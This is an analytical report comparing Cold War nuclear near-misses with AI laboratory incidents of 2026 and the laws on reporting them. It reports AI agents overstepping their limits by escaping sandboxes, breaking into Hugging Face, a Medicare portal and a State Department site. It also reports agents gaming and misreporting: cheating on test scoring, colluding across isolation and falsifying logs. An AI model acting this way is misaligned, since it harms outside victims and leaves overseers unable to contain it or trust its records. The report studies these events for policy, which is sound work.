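The change was also limited. SAC kept some armed bombers on the ground, ready to take off quickly, and continued to fly alert missions without nuclear weapons. By 1969 the Thule flights were avoiding Greenland's airspace even though they carried no nuclear weapons.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained nuclear incident that could increase the risk of war. Greenpeace has credited this agreement partly to the accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule. That is plausible, but the agreement came more than three years after the last of them, during wider arms negotiations, so the accidents can hardly have been the only cause.

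### Contamination mattered more than closeness to a nuclear explosion

If governments had responded to how close a bomb came to a nuclear explosion, Goldsboro should have had the largest effect of the three crashes, because Weapon 1 went through nearly its whole firing sequence. Palomares and Thule did more harm, although they were probably less likely to destroy a city.

The 1968 Thule crash posed a second danger that got almost no attention at the time. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who studied the NORAD alarms, later asked what would have happened if the burning bomber had hit the radar station it was watching. NORAD would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft simultaneously, as it would have expected to in a surprise attack with conventional weapons. Its only remaining way to find out what had happened would have been an unreliable undersea cable. Danish ministers and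 the press reacted to the weapons and the plutonium, but this near-miss led to no public change at the time. The base did not get a satellite link until 1974.

Most accidents involving nuclear weapons had no comparable political effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 that involved Air Force aircraft between February 1950 and January 1968, including Palomares and Thule. Some of the other 23 led to technical repairs, but none ended a programme that SAC wanted to keep.

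Harm on foreign soil was not enough by itself either. In January 1958 a bomber carrying a nuclear weapon burned at the American base at Sidi Slimane, Morocco, and left some contamination. The fire worried American diplomats, but it got little publicity and did not lead to a public dispute like the one in Denmark.

Spain and Denmark each had something the United States needed. Spain controlled its airspace, and Denmark could create difficulties over a base that housed an essential radar. North Carolina could not close its skies to the Air Force, and Goldsboro depended on its air base for jobs. So when an accident did harm abroad, a foreign government could put pressure on Washington, whether or not its own citizens were free to complain.

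### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest counterexample to the claim that only visible harm opens a policy window. In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and told the public six days later in a televised speech announcing a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Soviet forces had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot, but nobody used a nuclear weapon.

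Two agreements followed in 1963. In June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

The test ban is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it dealt with a harm that people already knew about. Atmospheric tests had been spreading radioactive fallout for years, and some of it ended up in milk and children's teeth. Campaigners had been demanding a ban since the 1950s, and the three governments had begun negotiating one in 1958. The crisis then gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger reason to finish the talks.

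The hotline is better evidence. During the crisis the two leaders had waited hours for each other's messages, and Khrushchev had his final reply broadcast on Radio Moscow to save time. Nobody died because of these delays, but they showed that a misunderstanding could last dangerously long, and the two governments acted on that. They also had a proposal ready, since the United States had included better communications in its disarmament proposals of April 1962. The hotline was also easy to accept because it did not require either side to give up a weapon, slow its bombers or admit a mistake.

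Visible harm is therefore not always necessary. In the Cuban missile crisis, what may have made up for its absence was that people around the world spent six days knowing they were in danger and not knowing how it would end. The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980 lasted minutes, and when people read about them in newspapers days later, they already knew that nothing had happened. Kennedy and Khrushchev also lived through the danger themselves and then had the power to act on it, whereas no officer put Carter on the line during any of the four threat assessment conferences.

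The danger from the nuclear-armed Soviet submarines near Cuba had no effect on the agreements of 1963, and most people didn't learn of it until about forty years later. It was a near-miss in the narrow sense, and it was as obscure as the Petrov alarm.

### Seven events compared

This table compares the four cases with the three events that had clearer effects. "Ready solution" means a remedy that someone had already proposed or begun to build.

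| Event | Disclosure lag | Visible harm | Affected group | Organised advocates | Ready solution | Policy result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Hours for the crash; under two years for the near-explosion, with errors | Three airmen died; tests found no contamination | A farming district that mostly supported the base | None for a change of policy | Safer arming parts | Faster repairs, out of public view |
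| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Six days | One pilot shot down; no nuclear use | Most of the world | Test-ban campaigners | Hotline and test ban | Both, in 1963 |
| Palomares, 1966 | One day | Seven airmen died; plutonium on farmland | Villagers and farmers | Spanish government | Ban on nuclear overflights | Spanish ban |
| Thule, 1968 | One day for the crash; over 25 years for the bomber's mission | One airman died; plutonium on sea ice | Greenlanders and clean-up workers | Danish government; American defence officials | End of airborne alert | Weapons removed the next day; new agreement with Denmark |
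| NORAD alarms, 1979–80 | Two to three days for the main alarms | None | Nobody in particular | Senators and auditors, on computers | Separate test computers | Technical repairs and a new SAC rule |
| Petrov alarm, 1983 | Nine years | None | Nobody in particular | None | Backup satellite, probably | Secret technical changes |
| Able Archer 83 | Five years for the story; much longer for the evidence | None | Nobody in particular | None in public | Changes to exercises | Little sign of change |

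Secrecy most plausibly explains why the Petrov alarm drew no public response. Nobody outside the Soviet military knew about it, so the public could not demand changes. The same is largely true of Able Archer until 1988. But newspapers reported the NORAD alarms within days, and those alarms led mostly to better equipment. Publicity alone was not enough to produce a large public response.

Thule also counts against the secrecy explanation. The two governments hid the flight's true purpose from the public for decades, and SAC had hidden it from its civilian superiors. Yet the weapons were taken off the aircraft within a day of the crash, because what the public could see was embarrassing enough to prompt the change.

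### Does a late disclosure always fail?

When disclosure is delayed until after a dangerous practice has ended, reformers can cite the event as a warning but cannot use it to stop the practice. This happened with Jones's memo on Goldsboro and Votintsev's account of the Petrov alarm.

Delay alone does not explain Goldsboro, because Ralph Lapp's 1962 account came early enough to matter and still had no known effect on policy. The case shows that an early claim could fail to influence policy when the public had no way to check it, though it is not a clean test of prompt disclosure.

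The aftermath of the Thule crash is the best evidence that late disclosure can still matter. In the 1980s Danes who had worked on the clean-up began to report illnesses, and in 1987 almost 200 of them took legal action against the United States. They lost, but the case led to the release of hundreds of classified documents. More American documents came out in the 1990s and contradicted the Danish government's claim that the bomber had come to Greenland only because of an emergency. This caused a scandal in 1995, more than 27 years after the crash.

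That year the Danish government paid 1,700 workers 50,000 kroner each and commissioned a history of the flights. The researchers published 614 pages of analysis and 102 documents in 1997, according to the State Department. They found that in 1957 Prime Minister H. C. Hansen had quietly allowed the United States to store nuclear weapons in Greenland, despite Denmark's public policy. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) describes the original crash as a political crisis that exposed contradictions in that policy.

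Danish authorities have rejected the claim that radiation made the workers ill, while the workers say that nobody monitored their health well enough to find out. The argument about delay depends more on the fact that living people still had a claim against a government, which gave them a reason to keep asking questions. One of their lawsuits helped to produce the evidence. A near-miss that hurts nobody leaves no such group, and Eric Schlosser got Jones's memo because he was writing a book.

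Harm and secrecy are connected because visible damage makes an event difficult to hide, and people who believe it harmed them keep pressing for information that is still secret. The lack of harm at Goldsboro may have reduced both the alarm in 1961 and the number of people who later looked for the records.

### Does the lack of harm explain the rest?

The lack of harm fits the table better than secrecy or delay. The three events of 1979–83 injured no one and led to no large public change in policy. Palomares and Thule contaminated land or ice, and both led to new restrictions. Cuba is the only clear exception, and it was a far larger event than the others.

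But harm does not explain which remedies governments chose. In nearly every case they adopted a measure that was already available and acceptable to the responsible organisation, such as NORAD's separate test computers. Taking land-based missiles off high alert after 1980 would have been a much larger change, and no foreign government had the power to insist on it.

Officials can also influence what kind of problem an event appears to be. DeLeo and colleagues note that when an event seems unforeseeable, those responsible can attribute it to chance instead of human failing. That was easy to do with a faulty 46-cent chip, but harder with plutonium on a tomato field, because the Air Force had chosen to fly hydrogen bombs over the field every day.

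### How people judge a narrow escape

Psychological experiments offer one reason why even people who know about a near-miss may fail to act on it. Management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008).

In one experiment, people read one of three accounts of a manager who made the same poor decisions about an unmanned spacecraft. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the decisions caused a fault, and only the craft's lucky position relative to the sun saved the mission. In the third, the same fault ruined the mission. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

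In another experiment, reported by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, people controlled a simulated Mars rover in bad weather. They could drive on, or lose time by stopping to protect the wheels. Everyone knew that driving carried a 40 per cent chance of serious damage, but some had also heard that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed. Of those people, 75 per cent drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Hearing about past luck seems to have made the same odds feel less threatening.

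Near-misses can also make people more cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tested people's decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise during hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards. When the description made it look like a disaster that almost happened, people became more willing to take precautions.

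This closely resembles the disagreement between Bickelman and Jones over whether Goldsboro's safeguards had worked. The experiments suggest that reassuring descriptions, besides comforting the public, may make the people in charge more willing to accept the next risk.

This comparison calls for caution because most participants were making hypothetical choices in a short exercise, while nuclear officials had staffs, technical reports and a great deal at stake. Participants in the rover experiment also knew the exact odds, so earlier successes gave them no new information. In real life the odds are usually unknown, so it is reasonable to learn something from an escape.

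How much an official should learn from a run of successes depends on the size of the risk. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that an operation fails 40 per cent of the time or 1 per cent of the time. After three successes, she should be about 82 per cent confident in the lower figure. When both possible risks are small, as with the switch at Goldsboro, a few successes give little evidence about which is correct, so they should have reassured nuclear officials very little.

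These experiments also do not apply to people who never heard of the event. They may help explain why SAC and the Pentagon were slow to change, and perhaps why newspaper readers lost interest in NORAD's computers, but they cannot explain why Soviet citizens did not respond to the Petrov alarm in 1983.

### What seven cases cannot settle

The comparison has too few cases to separate the possible causes. The table lists five conditions that might affect policy: prompt disclosure, visible harm, an affected group, organised advocates and a ready solution. Even if each is treated as either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and the seven events can cover at most seven of them.

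The conditions also tend to occur together. At Palomares and Thule, the contamination created an affected group, brought in a foreign government and made the accident impossible to hide, so it is hard to say which of these mattered most. The seven cases don't include a fully publicized accident that scattered plutonium over an American town, which would help to show whether the harm or the foreign government mattered more. They also don't include the opposite combination, a false alarm that began at a base in an allied country and appeared in the press the next day.

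Timing may also explain some of the apparent effect of harm or publicity. McNamara could argue against airborne alert in 1966 because the United States had a large missile force, which it did not have in 1961. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted better relations after the Cuban missile crisis, whereas détente was collapsing when NORAD's computers failed.

The table is also limited to near-misses that became known, and secret ones are the most likely to be missing. Suppose there had been twenty near-misses, ten public and ten secret, and that five of the public ones changed policy. Of the fifteen that had no effect, ten, or two-thirds, were secret. If seven of the secret ones never came to light, historians would count only eight failures, three of them secret. Secrecy would appear to account for about a third of the failures instead of two-thirds.

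The known cases also come disproportionately from the United States, which has released far more records than the Soviet Union or China. People tend to remember a near-miss that changed policy as something else, such as a crisis or a contamination scandal, so a list of forgotten near-misses will contain few that opened a policy window. A list of near-misses also can't include a false alarm or an accident that ended in nuclear war, so it will always make the safeguards look more successful than they may have been.

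## How soon were the AI laboratory incidents of 2026 disclosed, and what followed?

The main AI laboratory incidents known from 2026 became public within about six months, much faster than the near-explosion at Goldsboro or the Petrov alarm but more slowly than the main NORAD alarms, which reached the newspapers in two or three days. An AI laboratory incident is an event in which a developer's system, during testing, training or internal use, causes or nearly causes harm or acts outside its authorisation. Most involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain their mistakes, but in these cases the agents reached other people's computers.

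### Who disclosed what, and when

The developers in the table are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure | First disclosed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Probably July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
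| Google's Gemini models breach outside systems | May | Unclear | Unclear | September; Google confirmed it around the 19th | The press |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications | May and August | Unclear | By October | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | Australian government |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July for the breach, 21 July for OpenAI's part | Hugging Face |

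Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to disclose a breach, and its disclosure probably prompted some of the others. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the attack, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its three breaches two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, and the Anadolu Agency reported that they had happened during misconfigured tests. Meta also admitted that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August while reviewing billions of past runs.

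If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, some of the other lags in the table might have been much longer.

### Hugging Face: the victim spoke first

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was and had reported the attack to the police. OpenAI did not know either, and it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), drawing on a talk the company gave in August.

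On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, under a headline saying that it and Hugging Face had partnered "to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline was defensible, like the Air Force's word "unarmed" at Goldsboro, but a reader could hardly have guessed from it that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

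OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its technical report on the incident describes an agent that tried on 8 May to bypass the block on its internet access because it could not finish its task offline. The attempt failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of the models' hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

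On 5 July, after a server failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They blocked the routes the agents had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents began to get out through a different flaw. The fix had been too narrow, as NORAD's first repairs after November 1979 had been.

OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It said the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood in early July how much the agents were communicating with one another. As at NORAD and in the Soviet bunker, the organisation had information about the fault, but at OpenAI that information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

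OpenAI published a fuller account only after outsiders pressed for it. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, about five weeks after its first announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote the same day that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

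### Medicare: where the 83 days went

In June an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending. When it could not get non-public data from one government agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It retrieved public and non-public data. The government believes none of it was personal.

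Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November. The breach happened before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had written it up by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

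So the prime minister's office learned of the breach after about 92 days, and the delay had three separate causes:

- For up to 54 days OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done.
- For at least 29 days it knew and did not tell the government.
- For nine days the news was inside the Australian government.

A law requiring companies to report promptly would mainly shorten the second part. The first was the longest, and only better monitoring can shorten it. OpenAI seems to have improved its monitoring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off if a model in testing uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another unauthorised access.

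The public learned of the Medicare breach from the government, and Health Tech World published *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) on 24 September. Officials had earlier worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

### Who controls the evidence?

The government held all the records of the Goldsboro accident, whereas Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, separate from OpenAI's. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI could not have kept the breach secret, although it might have kept its own role secret for longer.

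Services Australia is a less encouraging example, since it apparently did not know about its break-in until OpenAI told it almost three months later. Victims can disclose only the breaches they know about, and there is no outside victim when agents stay within their developer's own network, as in OpenAI's server compromise of early July. OpenAI told the server software's maker about the flaw on 6 July, but the public learned that agents had exploited it only after the Hugging Face breach had forced an investigation. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public has heard of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

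METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days, where they examined some of the company's records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test, and the agents seemed mainly to want information about how the test was scored.

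The researchers saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the event, much sooner than historians of the Cold War got such access, and they took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their findings, but the researchers wrote that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in on OpenAI's network. They could therefore establish what the agents did in July much better than why the company had missed the warnings in May and June. Hart and Goldwater had a similar difficulty in 1980, when they relied heavily on what the Air Force told them, though as senators they did not need NORAD's permission to publish.

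The records were also less reliable than a bomb's switches. Agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated. All the falsification that the researchers saw was small in scale, and where agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scoring, not human investigators. Even so, an investigator of a future incident cannot assume that the log is correct. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning.

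METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training taught the behaviour. These might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has already found part of the cause of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, a problem that repairing a server would not fix.

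### Are the lags really so short?

It is too early to say that AI incidents are disclosed within months while nuclear ones take decades. Any April incident known by December 2026 had to have been disclosed within eight months. Suppose twenty incidents happened in the spring, with ten disclosed within six months and the other ten after five years. A researcher compiling a table in December would find only the first ten and conclude that disclosure takes six months at most.

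The same would have been true of a list of nuclear near-misses compiled at the end of 1983. It could have included the NORAD alarms and Goldsboro, which Lapp and McNamara had described, but not the Petrov alarm or the reaction to Able Archer.

There are still good reasons to expect shorter disclosure lags for AI. Agents often leave traces on other people's computers, and most AI companies' work is not covered by secrecy laws like those that bound Petrov and Parker Jones. Smaller organisations have also been open about their failures. In October the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, and the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. By November both organisations had published accounts of the incident, though nobody had been harmed and no regulator required it. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical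 AI regulator*, thinks each was open partly because it was certain the other would publish. This is plausible, but that incentive would be absent if only one organisation knew about an incident.

### Which responses did the incidents cause?

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face breach by withdrawing the hacking test on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model that had done most of the damage. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. A wider pause in September covered most work in which its most capable models could use tools. Press reports linked this pause to an earlier incident but differed on which one. The Associated Press cited agents that had probed American government websites, while the Press Trust of India cited an agent that got past internet restrictions on 20 September.

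It is harder to say that the incidents led to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with incidents like these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. But Amodei also argued that companies and governments should coordinate on how fast AI advances, and concern about that pace is much older than the breaches.

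US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September because of the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but it had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. It is difficult to tell how much the incidents contributed. They had made safety a prominent issue by then, but so had Amodei's essay. Trump had also just said that he did not want to put brakes on AI, and a voluntary accord suited his wish to be seen to act without regulating.

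The link between disclosure and response is clearer for the October case. That month, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had been asked to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the form would not load, the model found the real one on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026) describes the reaction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Within days it had put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process, and three federal agencies had published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training.

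### Australia's response

Australia was working on AI policy before anyone in its government knew about the Medicare breach. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI and a single national framework, as the Science Media Centre reported at the time. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (21 July 2026) lists further plans, including a legal duty of care for digital services.

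The breach made these plans more specific. The government ordered a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, finding ways to encourage companies to report near-misses, and exploring a new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose large fines. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has not published the review's findings.

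The damage was small, and Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy. The agent had broken no current law, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The breach therefore counts against the idea that an event must cause serious, visible harm to influence policy.

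It also resembles Palomares and Thule in that the victim was a foreign government, with its own reason to be angry and its own power to act. Albanese complained to Altman directly and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it was the first incident of its kind that any government had been told about. Much of the remedy was already in preparation, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome one part of it, a law requiring them to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

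### Did anyone question more than the sandboxes?

The official inquiries into the NORAD alarms dealt only with computers. In 2026, some official bodies asked the broader question of whether companies should be building AI systems without outside control.

On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released proposals for independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers, and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) connects the proposals with "dozens of recent incidents". On the same day, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which argues that the incidents had damaged public trust in AI and lists the lack of mandatory reporting among ten gaps in British safeguards. The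 committee wants a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

These were still only proposals on 30 November, when *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed that, in practice, companies were deciding how, when and what to report.

### Warning or routine?

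Some people who study AI risk have long hoped for a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to prompt action without being a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, thinks the Hugging Face attack was a major one. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees a real chance that Congress will act after the November elections. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and he guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the vote against Trump's party. He thinks a law requiring companies to report incidents to Congress might win very large majorities. A stronger law would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to survive a veto. Democrats will have 56 senators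 and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all agreed, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that this many Republicans would join them at the present level of concern.

In his 2022 online essay *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argued that COVID-19 had not led governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these breaches, so if he is right, the theft of a few files is unlikely to change policy either.

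The number of incidents could make policy change more likely or less likely. Newsom's office could cite dozens of cases, whereas NORAD's critics had a handful. But each incident that ends without much damage may teach people that such events are survivable, as the rover experiment suggests. The responses of 2026 fit the first possibility somewhat better, since new breaches were still prompting new demands in Washington and Canberra months after the initial one. It is early to judge, however, because Birkland's two-year period for the Hugging Face breach runs until July 2028.

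## Which AI laboratory incidents must be reported, and who sees the reports?

California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, but it did not require OpenAI to tell the state about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The rules in all three jurisdictions mostly cover incidents that have already done serious harm, and developers send the reports to officials, not to the public.

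### What counts as a reportable incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
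- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

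The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, uses the same four categories. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois has a law with the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The EU's AI Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It sets a lower threshold for a "serious incident", which can be a single death, serious harm to property, the environment or a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds reporting deadlines and a category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

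| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | The same | Serious harm of several kinds; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
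| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Less clear before a model is on the market |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
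| Regular report on incidents | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2027 | Anonymised totals, yearly from 2028 | None required |

In both states, developers must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The entry on internal use in Europe is uncertain because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but companies that sign the Code promise to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. California and New York clearly include models that only the developer's own staff use. Both states also require larger developers to send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months.

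California legislators first planned to make these internal risk assessments public. They later changed this to confidential summaries and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amended bill. The law classes only companies with annual revenue above $500 million as large, so $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

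### A test that goes wrong and harms nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model in March 2027. The model finds a password and uses it to enter a part of the company's network it has no permission to access. Staff stop it within an hour. It has damaged nothing and reached no computer outside the company.

In California and New York, the first three categories don't apply because nobody is hurt, and the fourth doesn't apply if the model made no attempt to hide what it did. The company then doesn't have to report the incident, and the public would learn of it only if the company or an employee chose to disclose it.

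Now suppose the model also altered its activity log to hide the intrusion. This looks like deception, but the company would still have to decide whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the company discovered the incident on 1 March and immediately decided that it showed such a risk, it would have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. The reports would be confidential. The incident might appear in the states' yearly totals the following January, without the company's name. The two statutes require officials to send these totals to the governor and legislators but do not require them to publish the totals.

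Under the EU rules, neither version would normally count as a serious incident, because nobody suffered serious harm. But the Code mentions near-misses as a possible reason for a company to revise the model safety report it files with the AI Office. The AI Office might therefore hear of the incident, but the public probably would not.

Arnold and Llerena applied the American definition to the Hugging Face attack and found it uncertain whether the attack met any part of the fourth category. The hardest requirement to meet was the increase in catastrophic risk, since the attack had caused little financial loss and no injuries. They object that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or showed an increase in catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it. Reporting is supposed to prompt that investigation, so it makes little sense to require the findings before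 a report.

The law exempts safety tests only if they are designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. A better explanation for why the attack was not reportable is that it caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage.

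A rule that requires reports only after harm also informs officials late. If each unauthorised escape had an independent 2 per cent chance of injuring someone, the first injury would come, on average, at the fiftieth escape, and the chance that the first twenty escapes produced no report would be about two in three. A rule that covered near-misses would produce a report after the first escape, but officials would have to sort through many more reports of minor faults.

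### The case for confidential reports

SB 53's stated reason for secrecy is that details of an incident could threaten public safety or interfere with the response. This is a serious concern when a model has found a flaw in widely used software, because publishing the details before the maker has fixed it would help criminals attack the software's users.

That argument supports delaying publication better than it supports permanent secrecy. Fixing the flaw removes most of the danger of publishing it, but neither state law sets a date when a report becomes public. The government kept Parker Jones's memo on Goldsboro secret for 44 years, long after the details could have helped anyone sabotage a bomb of that type.

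Confidentiality can also encourage people to admit mistakes. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. It grew out of a near-miss in the autumn of 1974, when a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach those of other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

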